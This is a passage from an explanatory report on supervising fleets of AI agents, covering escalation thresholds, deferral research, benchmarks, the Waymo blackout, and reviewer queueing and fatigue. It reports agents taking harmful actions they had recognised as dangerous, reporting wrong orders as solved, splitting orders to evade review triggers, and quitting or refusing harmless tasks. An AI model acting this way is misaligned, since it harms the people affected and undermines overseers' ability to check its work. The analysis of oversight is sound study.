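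*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole. The argument has three steps: AI causes several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment; these harms do much more damage together than they would separately; and the total is large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The second step relies mainly on harms that weaken society's ability to respond to other harms. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, wealthy people can shield themselves and see less reason to act, and disinformation can make it harder to agree on what the problem is. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peak left British health services with little spare capacity.

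Bales acknowledges that the last step is the most speculative. A weakened society might allow a few people to concentrate power, let competing AI systems make most important decisions, or fail to resist an AI takeover. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately focuses on cases where the harms outweigh the benefits. He concedes in a footnote that interactions can also help, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

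That concession is close to the opposing view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that this gives people time to find and fix failures. They also point out that having a person approve each action is only one form of control. Companies can also monitor systems, restrict their permissions and build in automatic stops, and they have commercial and legal reasons to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about accidents, inequality and concentrated power, and they recommend making society more resilient instead of trying to keep AI in the hands of a few firms, which they argue would create single points of failure.

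Both sides can agree that small harms happen and sometimes combine. They differ on four conditions.

| | For failures to become a catastrophe | For institutions to contain them |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Decisions affect many organisations or regions | Most harm stays where it began |
| Coupling | Effects spread before anyone can intervene | Delays and spare capacity leave time to act |
| Shared flaws | Many systems fail in the same way | Differences between systems keep failures separate |
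| Recovery | Harm outpaces repair or damages the means of repair | People repair the harm and fix its cause |

Failures of this kind are likely to spread more widely. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents under one organisation, agents that share rules across several organisations, and agents that meet on the open internet. The purchasing company can change all 50 of its own agents, but if a rival's agents join the rush for valves, or the distributor's pricing agent makes the rush worse, the failure may be beyond any one company's control.

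The evidence on coupling is mixed. A company can often cancel an order, and ordinary businesses seem to be adopting agents slowly enough to give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. But OpenAI's own researchers adopted agents much faster, so the technology can spread quickly where it is useful and faces few obstacles. Some markets are also much more tightly coupled than hospital purchasing, as sudden crashes in automated trading have shown.

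The case for shared flaws is stronger, at least in the laboratory. Yu and colleagues found large losses when agents received the same false information. Many companies rent the same few models, so errors correlated within one fleet could also be correlated across competing fleets.

Recovery is the condition on which the two sides disagree most, and the experiments offer some support for containment. In the discount experiment, at least one record misstated the request's status in 96 runs, and later steps caught the mistake before it reached the customer in 60 of them. But 35 of those 60 catches came at a single point, when the sales agent decided whether to send the email. In another experiment, a coordinating agent passed over the only reviewer equipped to check a contract in 149 of 240 runs, but every later safeguard also failed in only 6 runs. These results come from small simulated offices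 and provide almost no evidence about whether a government could cope with several emergencies at once.

In the valve example, recovery is fairly easy. The region still has 1,500 valves, so the 12 hospitals that got none could borrow from the 37 that have four weeks' supply, if someone notices the shortage and the others agree to share. If every hospital had already fitted a defective valve, the problem would be much harder to fix.

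The risk depends heavily on how often the four conditions occur together. Suppose the fleet's decisions combine harmfully 20 times a year, and each condition holds in one case in ten. If the conditions are independent, all four hold in 20 × 0.1^4 = 0.002 cases a year, or one catastrophe every 500 years. If every failure that spreads widely and quickly also involves a shared flaw and overwhelms the people who would repair it, the figure is 20 × 0.1^2 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Bales's argument implies that the conditions tend to occur together, because harm in one area weakens the response in others, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect separate institutions to catch what the first one misses. Nobody has measured how often the conditions coincide for AI agents. A second safeguard adds little if it relies on the same model, database or exhausted staff as the first.

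## Choosing which decisions to send to a person

Human buyers don't share the agents' model, but they can't review all 10,000 decisions a day, so the purchasing company needs a way to choose which ones to escalate.

### A rule for escalating

Let p be the chance that an agent's choice will cause serious harm, L the loss if it does, and c the chance that a reviewer would catch a harmful choice. Review reduces the expected loss from pL to (1 − c)pL, because only the harm that the reviewer misses gets through. If R is the combined loss from the reviewer's time and the delay, sending the decision to a person is worthwhile when cpL > R, or equivalently when p > R/(cL).

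Researchers have measured reviewers' catch rates for harmful proposals as far apart as 13.6% and 89%. If a harmful choice costs $100,000 and a review costs $50, a review is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.37% at the lower catch rate, or above 0.056% at the higher one.

The fleet's agents make errors in 0.1% of high-stakes tradeoffs, a rate between the two thresholds. Reviewing all 25,000 of a year's tradeoffs would cost $1.25 million. The better reviewer would prevent about 22 of the 25 expected errors, saving $2.2 million, but the worse one would prevent only 3 or 4, saving $340,000.

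Review would be much more cost-effective if we knew which decisions were riskiest. If 10 of the day's 100 tradeoffs each carry a 0.91% risk and the other 90 carry 0.01%, the average is still 0.1%. Escalating only those 10 would cost $125,000 a year, and the better reviewer would still prevent about 20 errors. Even the worse reviewer would then be worth the money.

The rule leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking harmless actions. If the reviewer blocks a share f of harmless proposals and each mistaken block costs G, the condition becomes c × p × L > R + f(1 − p)G. With f at 5% and G at $2,000, the better reviewer's threshold triples, from 0.056% to 0.17%. The rule also treats c as fixed, though an overloaded reviewer probably catches less. Because it applies to each decision separately, it would let through every order in the rush for valves after the factory fire.

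For the untested valve, R may be far more than $50, because a two-day delay for review could lead to a death. The company can avoid most of that cost by letting the agent place the order and escalate it at the same time, as long as a buyer reviews it within the reversal window. L is also far more than $100,000. US regulators value preventing one death at over $10 million, which makes the better reviewer worth asking whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.00056%, or about 1 in 180,000. By the rule of three, the company would need more than 500,000 error-free trials to show that an agent's risk was lower than that. So when a decision could kill someone, the stakes alone are nearly always enough reason to send it to a person, whatever the agent's estimate of p.

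### From the reject option to learning to defer

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a similar rule in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could reject a doubtful character and leave it to a person, which researchers now call the reject option. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and t for a rejection, the machine should reject a character whenever the probability that its best guess is correct is below 1 − t.

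*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking a person, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure. With the purchasing company's figures of $50 for a review and $100,000 for a mistake, it would have to be 99.95% sure to act alone. The formula leaves out the reviewer's catch rate, so in effect it assumes the reviewer is always right.

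Learning to defer drops that assumption. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed ways to train a model to take an expert's errors into account. Ignoring the time and money spent on asking, the model should hand over a case whenever the expert is more likely to be right. It should keep a case it is 70% sure of if the expert would be right 60% of the time, and hand over one it is 90% sure of if the expert would be right 99% of the time. To use this method, the purchasing company would need records of how its buyers had handled similar shortages, and it would have very few for the rare cases that matter most.

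A confidence score doesn't measure stakes. If an agent is 99% sure of a glove order and a mistake would cost $20 to correct, the expected loss is 20 cents. If a mistake on a valve decision would cost $100,000, the expected loss at the same confidence is $1,000. At best, the score provides the p in the rule, but not L. In a real tradeoff it may not even provide p, because an agent can be sure of its choice without having noticed what it is giving up.

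Models' confidence is also unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating the case. Each case came with a hint that gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in such cases. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, but four other models still escalated most cases at 90%. Without the hint, the models behaved as if they were right 76% to 97% of the time, but their actual average accuracy was 75% to 80%. Neither size nor model family predicted how readily a model would escalate.

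Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. A small Qwen model trained to write out the cost calculation decided correctly nearly 100% of the time, including on a type of decision that was not in its training. But the hint had supplied the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed that figure, the model generated its own, usually too high, and decided correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio. The arithmetic is evidently easy to teach, and estimating p is the hard part. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It describes a model that keeps updating its estimate of how likely it is to succeed and defers to a stronger model when that is worth the cost, and it proves that the method's performance is limited by the accuracy of those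 estimates.

### Passing only the exceptions upwards

Companies had to choose which problems to send up the hierarchy long before they had AI agents. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano modelled a firm whose workers meet some problems often and others rarely. Learning to solve a type of problem takes effort, and so does explaining a problem to a colleague. The most efficient arrangement is for front-line workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass whatever they can't solve to a smaller group above them. Easier learning lets each level solve more problems itself and pass fewer up, while easier communication leads front-line workers to learn less and ask more.

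The purchasing fleet looks a lot like this, with agents handling the 9,900 ordinary decisions and buyers the exceptions. Better AI models would make knowledge easier to acquire, so Garicano's model suggests that buyers would see fewer but harder cases. But Garicano's workers know when they don't have a solution, whereas an agent can order the wrong valve and report the problem as solved. In the model, every solved problem is also worth the same amount, so problems move up because they are rare. In the fleet, an order for a common drug may be high-stakes, and the first request for purple printer paper may not matter at all.

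### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't learn by trial and error because one mistake may be irreparable. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's chance of getting through all T steps safely. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

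They prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks about a vanishing share of its decisions is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. They then prove that it is possible under two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over between similar situations, so that following the mentor's answer from a slightly different case adds only a slight risk. The agent imitates the mentor as well as it can, but asks whenever the current situation is too different from every recorded case in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. As the run gets longer, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of decisions it asks about falls towards zero.

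In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee to agents that also have to do useful work, but they caution that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that the agent's questions become rarer only slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on the share of decisions the agent asks about shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of decisions in the run. With n = 10, and ignoring constants, the bound is about half for a run of a million decisions and reaches 1% only for a run of 10^44. Starting the agent with existing records could lower the bound considerably.

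For the purchasing company, the assumptions matter more than the rate. The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor makes poor decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all where there is no mentor who is almost always safe. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. The substitute valve has the same dimensions as the tested one, so an agent that compared parts by size and price would treat the order as familiar and not ask for help.

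### Telling agents to quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried something much simpler, telling agents when to stop. They gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each instruction left out something important. In one task, the user wanted to send all their bitcoin to the address in a saved note, but the note contained two addresses.

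Each model worked under three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting, another allowed it, and the strictest required it if the agent couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Scores for four of the models under the baseline and strictest prompts appear below.

| | Safety: baseline | Safety: strictest | Helpfulness: baseline | Helpfulness: strictest | Tasks quit: strictest |
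|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 8% |

Giving models permission to quit raised their average safety score by 0.17, and the strictest prompt raised it by 0.40. The strictest prompt lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03, but the drop was about 0.10 among the six proprietary models, which had most of the safety gains. Helpfulness rose slightly among the open models, most of which rarely quit. Frequent quitting isn't the only way to be safe, since GPT-5 was nearly as safe as Claude Sonnet 4 but quit a sixth as often.

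Every task contained a hazard, so the experiment can't show how often these models would quit harmless tasks. In the purchasing fleet, 99% of decisions are not high-stakes tradeoffs, so even a low rate of needless quitting would produce many false alarms.

### Whether agents ask at the right moments

Models escalate when a dilemma is obvious. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked six of their models whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash, and the models escalated 68% to 100% of these cases. A cancelled valve delivery is a much less obvious dilemma. Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, but the number doesn't show whether they are the right ones.

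*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, and guessing scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Skill at the tasks had little to do with knowing when to hold back. Some agents also noticed the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then found no suitable seat.

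In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person questions. With all the facts supplied, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved under 40%. It asked for 61% of the missing facts in database tasks and 35% in programming tasks. Many gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude could read the database task but not look at the database, it asked for only 11% of the missing facts. The purchasing company therefore can't rely on sorting decisions when it assigns the work.

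Asking relevant questions seems to be a trainable skill. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa.

Unlike a missing fact, a high-stakes tradeoff may not get in the way of finishing the job, because nothing stops the agent from buying the untested valve. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this sort of danger. In one task, an agent books a spa session for a client. The agent has to combine two pages to see the danger, because one shows only that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and the other shows only that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

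General-purpose models from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot took the harmful action in 18% to 92% of runs. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1% to 22%. The agents had nearly always opened the page they needed. One DeepSeek model described the conflict in its reasoning in over 80% of its harmful runs, so a model can recognise a danger and still not escalate the decision to a person.

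The leading proprietary models did much better. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of their five configurations completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions. GPT-6.1-sol at its low-effort setting had the best balance, causing harm in 3.6% of runs and completing 84% of the harmless versions.

When agents are poor at recognizing which choices to escalate, even an excellent reviewer can prevent only some of the harm. If the purchasing agents escalated only 35% of the choices that were going to cause harm, a reviewer who catches 89% would stop about 8 of the fleet's 25 yearly errors. The other 17 would get through, nearly all because the reviewer never saw them.

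### Who or what should trigger the escalation

The advantage of relying on the agent's own judgement is that the agent has the full context and can notice a conflict that nobody anticipated. But the agent is then deciding whether its own choices get checked. If it has persuaded itself that a substitute valve is "equivalent", it has no reason to send the decision to a person.

A fixed rule works even if the agent notices nothing wrong. If the ordering system escalates every order for a life-support part that isn't on the approved list, the valve order goes to a human buyer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which discusses AI in software security, proposes basing such rules on how bad the consequences could be, whether someone can reverse them, how urgent the action is, whether anyone can verify the result, and whether an attacker could exploit it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi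 and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying each safety requirement to a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named owner for the escalation. For the fleet, the signal might be a hospital with under three days' stock, the action a cancellable order, and the owner the buyer on duty. Rules fail when a part is in the wrong catalogue category or when nobody anticipated the danger, such as a faulty batch of an approved valve.

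The company could also train a separate classifier to score every proposed order. *INSIGHT* (2025) compared a trained help detector for robots with a threshold on the robot model's uncertainty. The threshold caught 80% of the times the robot needed help, but only 43% of its alarms were correct. The detector caught 70%, and 78% of its alarms were correct. But with weaker training labels, the detector caught only 22%. A company with 25 harmful errors a year would have few examples to train on, and would probably have to add simulated errors.

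A classifier built on the same model as the agents may also miss the same cases. In Ghanem's formula, the rate of errors that escape both equals the agent's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of all harmful orders. If its misses were unrelated to the agents' mistakes, 5 of the fleet's 25 errors would escape it. If the same orders are hard for both, and it misses 60% of the agents' errors, 15 would escape. Ghanem suggests measuring the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted independently. Here the ratio is 3, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the two fail independently.

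It seems best to use all three triggers and escalate a decision when any one of them fires, with fixed rules covering the decisions that could kill someone. This would cause more false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged just 2% of the 9,900 ordinary decisions would add 198 escalations a day, about twice the number of real tradeoffs. The company would also have to review a random sample of unflagged decisions, since it has no other way to find out before harm occurs what all three triggers miss.

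## How many decisions reviewers can handle

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis began requesting help faster than the company's staff could answer. The cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time, a single outage set off requests all over the city, and many cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

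City officials described the effects at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the Bay Area fleet at a little over 800 cars, so many probably stopped more than once, although some accounts treat each stoppage as a separate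 car.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars ran into trouble. Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m., 14 minutes after the mayor texted its chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to the timeline in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

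Waymo later updated the whole fleet's software to give cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark signals more decisively, which moves some decisions from people back to the cars. This is sensible if the remote assistants nearly always approved crossings, but Waymo didn't report how often they refused. The 7,000 crossings don't show whether the change is sensible either, because some of the cars may have crossed only after a person confirmed it was safe. Waymo also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

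### How a queue forms

Suppose the purchasing company escalates all 100 of its daily high-stakes tradeoffs over an eight-hour day, so the arrival rate is 12.5 an hour. It has three reviewers, and each decision takes one of them ten minutes on average. The service rate is then 6 an hour for each reviewer and 18 for the team. Utilisation, the share of time reviewers are busy, is 12.5/18, or 69%.

Although the reviewers have time to spare, some decisions still have to wait because escalations arrive unevenly. Four may come in within five minutes, and then none for half an hour. The Erlang-C formula, which engineers first used for telephone exchanges, gives the chance of waiting. Let λ be the arrival rate, μ the service rate of one reviewer, m the number of reviewers and u = λ/(mμ) their utilisation. The workload a = λ/μ is the average number of reviewers who are busy, here 2.08. Then:

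- A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m − 1)/(m − 1)!
- B = a^m/(m!(1 − u))
- chance of waiting = B/(A + B)
- mean wait = chance of waiting/(mμ − λ)

For the purchasing company, A is 5.25 and B is 4.93, so 48% of escalations wait. The mean wait, including escalations that don't wait, is 0.48/5.5 hours, or about five minutes. The mean wait rises steeply as the reviewers approach full utilisation.

| Escalations an hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
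|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 30% | 2 minutes |
| 12.5 | 69% | 48% | 5 minutes |
| 15 | 83% | 70% | 14 minutes |
| 17 | 94% | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 25 | over 100% | 100% | grows without limit |

The figures in the table are long-run averages. At 17 an hour, the queue would take days to build up fully, so a team that clears its backlog every evening would do better than these averages.

If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of the 9,900 ordinary decisions, those 99 false alarms would double the arrivals to 25 escalations an hour. The team could still review only 18 an hour, so the backlog would grow by seven an hour. After eight hours, 56 decisions would be waiting, and the last of them would wait about three more working hours. Five reviewers would bring the mean wait back down to about seven minutes.

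The company's reviewers could also fall behind without any extra escalations. If one reviewer is ill, capacity falls to 12 cases an hour, just below the arrival rate. The same happens if cases get harder and take 15 minutes each, which is plausible if better agents settle the easier ones themselves.

Hiring more reviewers gives limited relief when the load keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each takes. If this load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by only ln 2/ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. The purchasing company has 1.44 times the capacity it needs, so at that rate it would reach its limit in about 17 months. Naito is writing about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. The purchasing company has more control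 over its load, because it can stop adding agents or write rules that settle a whole class of cases.

### Escalations with a common cause

Erlang-C assumes that escalations arrive independently. The San Francisco blackout violated that assumption, and the factory fire in the earlier valve example would too. Suppose all 50 agents escalate their valve orders within a few minutes of hearing about the fire. Ordinary escalations keep arriving at 12.5 an hour, so the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 5.5 an hour, and clearing it takes nine hours of work. Those 50 cases would add just 0.2% to the year's total, so a company that set its staffing by the annual average would not anticipate the backlog.

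One remedy is to keep staff in reserve. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher who has advised the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Reserve staff are expensive, though, because they have little to do on most days.

Better sorting of requests might also help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor methods of ranking and assigning requests made delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. Some stalled cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Waymo told the city that it has since introduced a kind of triage.

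For the valve orders, combining the 50 escalations into one decision would be better still. A reviewer who took the orders one at a time could still leave 12 hospitals with nothing, as in the earlier example. A single decision about how to share the 1,500 valves avoids this and takes far less time than 50 separate reviews, but a mistake in it affects every hospital.

### Answering in time

Even when the queue is short, a reviewer's answer can come too late. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules while agents are running, sets a formal condition that the mean wait must be shorter than the reversal window. If it isn't, the company has to add reviewers, escalate earlier or block that type of action. When no reviewer can answer in time, the system denies the action. Besanson argues that allowing it would remove oversight whenever reviewers were overloaded.

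A company therefore has to choose its escalation rule and its staffing together, because any rule that sends more cases to reviewers also lengthens the wait for all of those cases.

The purchasing company easily meets the condition, with a mean wait of five minutes and a reversal window of about a day. But the condition is too weak when time is short. In Besanson's own example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager's decision, and the system denies it if none arrives. The purchasing company's mean wait would be within that limit. But if review times follow the distribution used in Erlang-C, its system would deny about 55% of such orders, because the review itself takes ten minutes on average and some waits are much longer than the mean. A better condition would limit the share of decisions that miss the deadline, with review time included. Counted that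 way, 99% of the company's escalations would get an answer within about an hour.

The right deadline also depends on whether review comes before or after the agent places an order. Besanson's system holds an order until someone approves it, so there is nothing to undo, and the deadline depends on how long the hospital can wait. If the agent places the order first and a buyer reviews it before it ships, the deadline is the reversal window. Denial can also be unsafe, as in the case of the ventilator valve.

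Besanson also suggests telling agents what the rules are, so that they propose fewer actions that need review. When reviewers are overloaded, halving escalations this way can help more than hiring more of them. At the purchasing company, escalations would fall from 25 an hour to 12.5, and the wait would return to five minutes. But an agent that knows what triggers a review can also avoid one, for instance by splitting a €60,000 order in two.

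### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem by asking how many robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it going again. While the operator helps one robot, the others work alone, so:

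fan-out = neglect time/interaction time + 1

Each of the 50 purchasing agents escalates twice in an eight-hour day, or once every 240 minutes. If each review takes ten minutes, the neglect time is 230 minutes and the fan-out is 230/10 + 1 = 24. The company would then need 50/24, or 2.08, reviewers, which equals the workload a in the queueing formula. At that staffing level, reviewers are never free and the queue keeps growing. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and a company that staffed to it would have constant backlogs.

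Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich explain that it shortens as a robot's task becomes more complex, for example when there are more obstacles in its way. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously. Each assistant covers about 43 cars, which is feasible if an answer takes one minute and each car can go 42 minutes between questions. If dark traffic signals cut the time between questions to five minutes, the fan-out falls to 6, and 800 cars would need 133 assistants.

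Those times are invented, because the real ones aren't public. Seven companies with self-driving vehicles, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The February ratio is also out of date. Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

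The formula leaves out the time robots spend waiting for a busy operator. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) corrects this by adding the wait to the interaction time. With a five-minute wait, the purchasing company's fan-out drops from 24 to about 16, close to its actual ratio of 50 agents to three reviewers.

Cummings and Mitchell studied people who each supervised four simulated military drones. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for their operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could handle by up to 67%. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated version in which operators managed by exception. The main cause of the waits was that operators didn't notice when a drone needed attention. A purchasing agent that escalates a decision alerts a reviewer to it, which should avoid some of this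 delay.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The purchasing company's reviewers are busy 69% of the time, so under this guideline they could take on about one more escalation a day. The operators in those studies were controlling vehicles in real time, so 70% may be too strict a limit for office workers who have a day to decide.

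Newer research suggests the older formulas are too optimistic. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) argues that neglect time mixes up what a robot can do alone with how its operator chooses to divide attention. Separating the two gave more accurate predictions in three experiments. Perkins also found that instructing robots in groups lets one person run more of them, but makes it harder to observe and direct each one. Combining 50 valve orders into one decision presumably has the same drawback.

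### When escalating everything is less safe

An overloaded team can let the queue grow, or it can work faster and check less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who keeps up with the queue but gets tired.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, mostly hard cases, and judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model scored the risk of most actions, and simple rules scored the clear cases. Every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead automatically. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of reviews reached its capacity. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, until it reached 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reached that minimum at the 65th review.

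Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at best rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When few actions go to the reviewer, the automatic system lets dangerous ones through, but a reviewer who has to check every action gets tired and misses dangerous ones that a fresh reviewer would have caught.

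Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, so the simulation shows only what follows if reviewers tire in this way. Experiments on real reviewers would have to test whether they do. The curve is optimistic in starting with a perfect reviewer, but pessimistic in assuming that the reviewer never recovers, even after a break. The best escalation rate, 64%, is also specific to this set of actions, two thirds of which were dangerous. In the purchasing fleet, 99% of decisions are not high-stakes, so escalating 64% of all decisions would make no sense.

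The same curve shows how false alarms could lead the purchasing company's reviewers to miss more harmful choices. Suppose each reviewer has a capacity of 25 decisions a day and harmful choices are spread evenly through the day. With 100 escalations a day, each reviewer sees about 33 and misses roughly 2% of the harmful ones. If false alarms double the total and the reviewers rush to finish all 200, each sees about 67 and misses about 27%. The number of harmful errors they miss each year would rise from less than one to about seven, even though the agents' choices had not changed.

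Besides reducing escalations, a company could have reviewers take the riskiest cases first. In the simulation, escalating everything does worse because safe cases use up the reviewer's attention before some dangerous ones arrive. With the riskiest cases first, adding safe ones at the end would do no harm, since even a tired reviewer who catches 20% of dangerous actions is better than none. The purchasing company could sort its cases this way because it usually has a day to decide. Waymo couldn't do so as easily with cars already standing in an intersection. Sorting also requires good risk scores, and Turan's scorer was weak on these cases. It could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one.

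### Allocating scarce review

The main choice in Turan's simulation is how many decisions to escalate. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) examines how to divide limited review between different kinds of work, and when there is too little review to cover them all.

Azevedo proposes using the least oversight that still meets a quality target. If an agent gets a share s of some type of task right without help, the amount of that work it should do under supervision is proportional to s√(s(1 − s)), up to a limit set by its record. This amount is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. Most of a much worse agent's work needs redoing anyway, and reviewers rarely find anything to correct when an agent is much better.

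The formula doesn't account for how much harm an error could do. Its value for an agent that is right 99.9% of the time is about a tenth of the maximum. The purchasing agents are that accurate on high-stakes tradeoffs, so the formula would give these decisions little priority even though a mistake could cost $100,000 or kill someone. A company would have to weight each type of task by the possible loss, as the escalation rule does.

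Azevedo's calculation of how much review a target requires seems more useful. If reviewers catch a share c of errors, the share of the work they must review to raise quality from s to a target q is:

(q − s)/((1 − s)c)

In Azevedo's example, an agent is right 55% of the time, the target is 80% and reviewers catch 65% of errors, so they must review at least 85% of the agent's work. To cut its harmful errors from 25 a year to 5, the purchasing company would have to raise accuracy from 99.9% (s) to 99.98% (q). Reviewers who catch 89% of errors would then have to review 90% of the high-stakes tradeoffs. For reviewers who catch only 13.6%, the formula gives nearly 600%, so they couldn't meet the target even if they reviewed everything. In such cases, Azevedo advises either waiting to delegate the work until the agent or the review improves, or breaking the task into parts that the system can manage.

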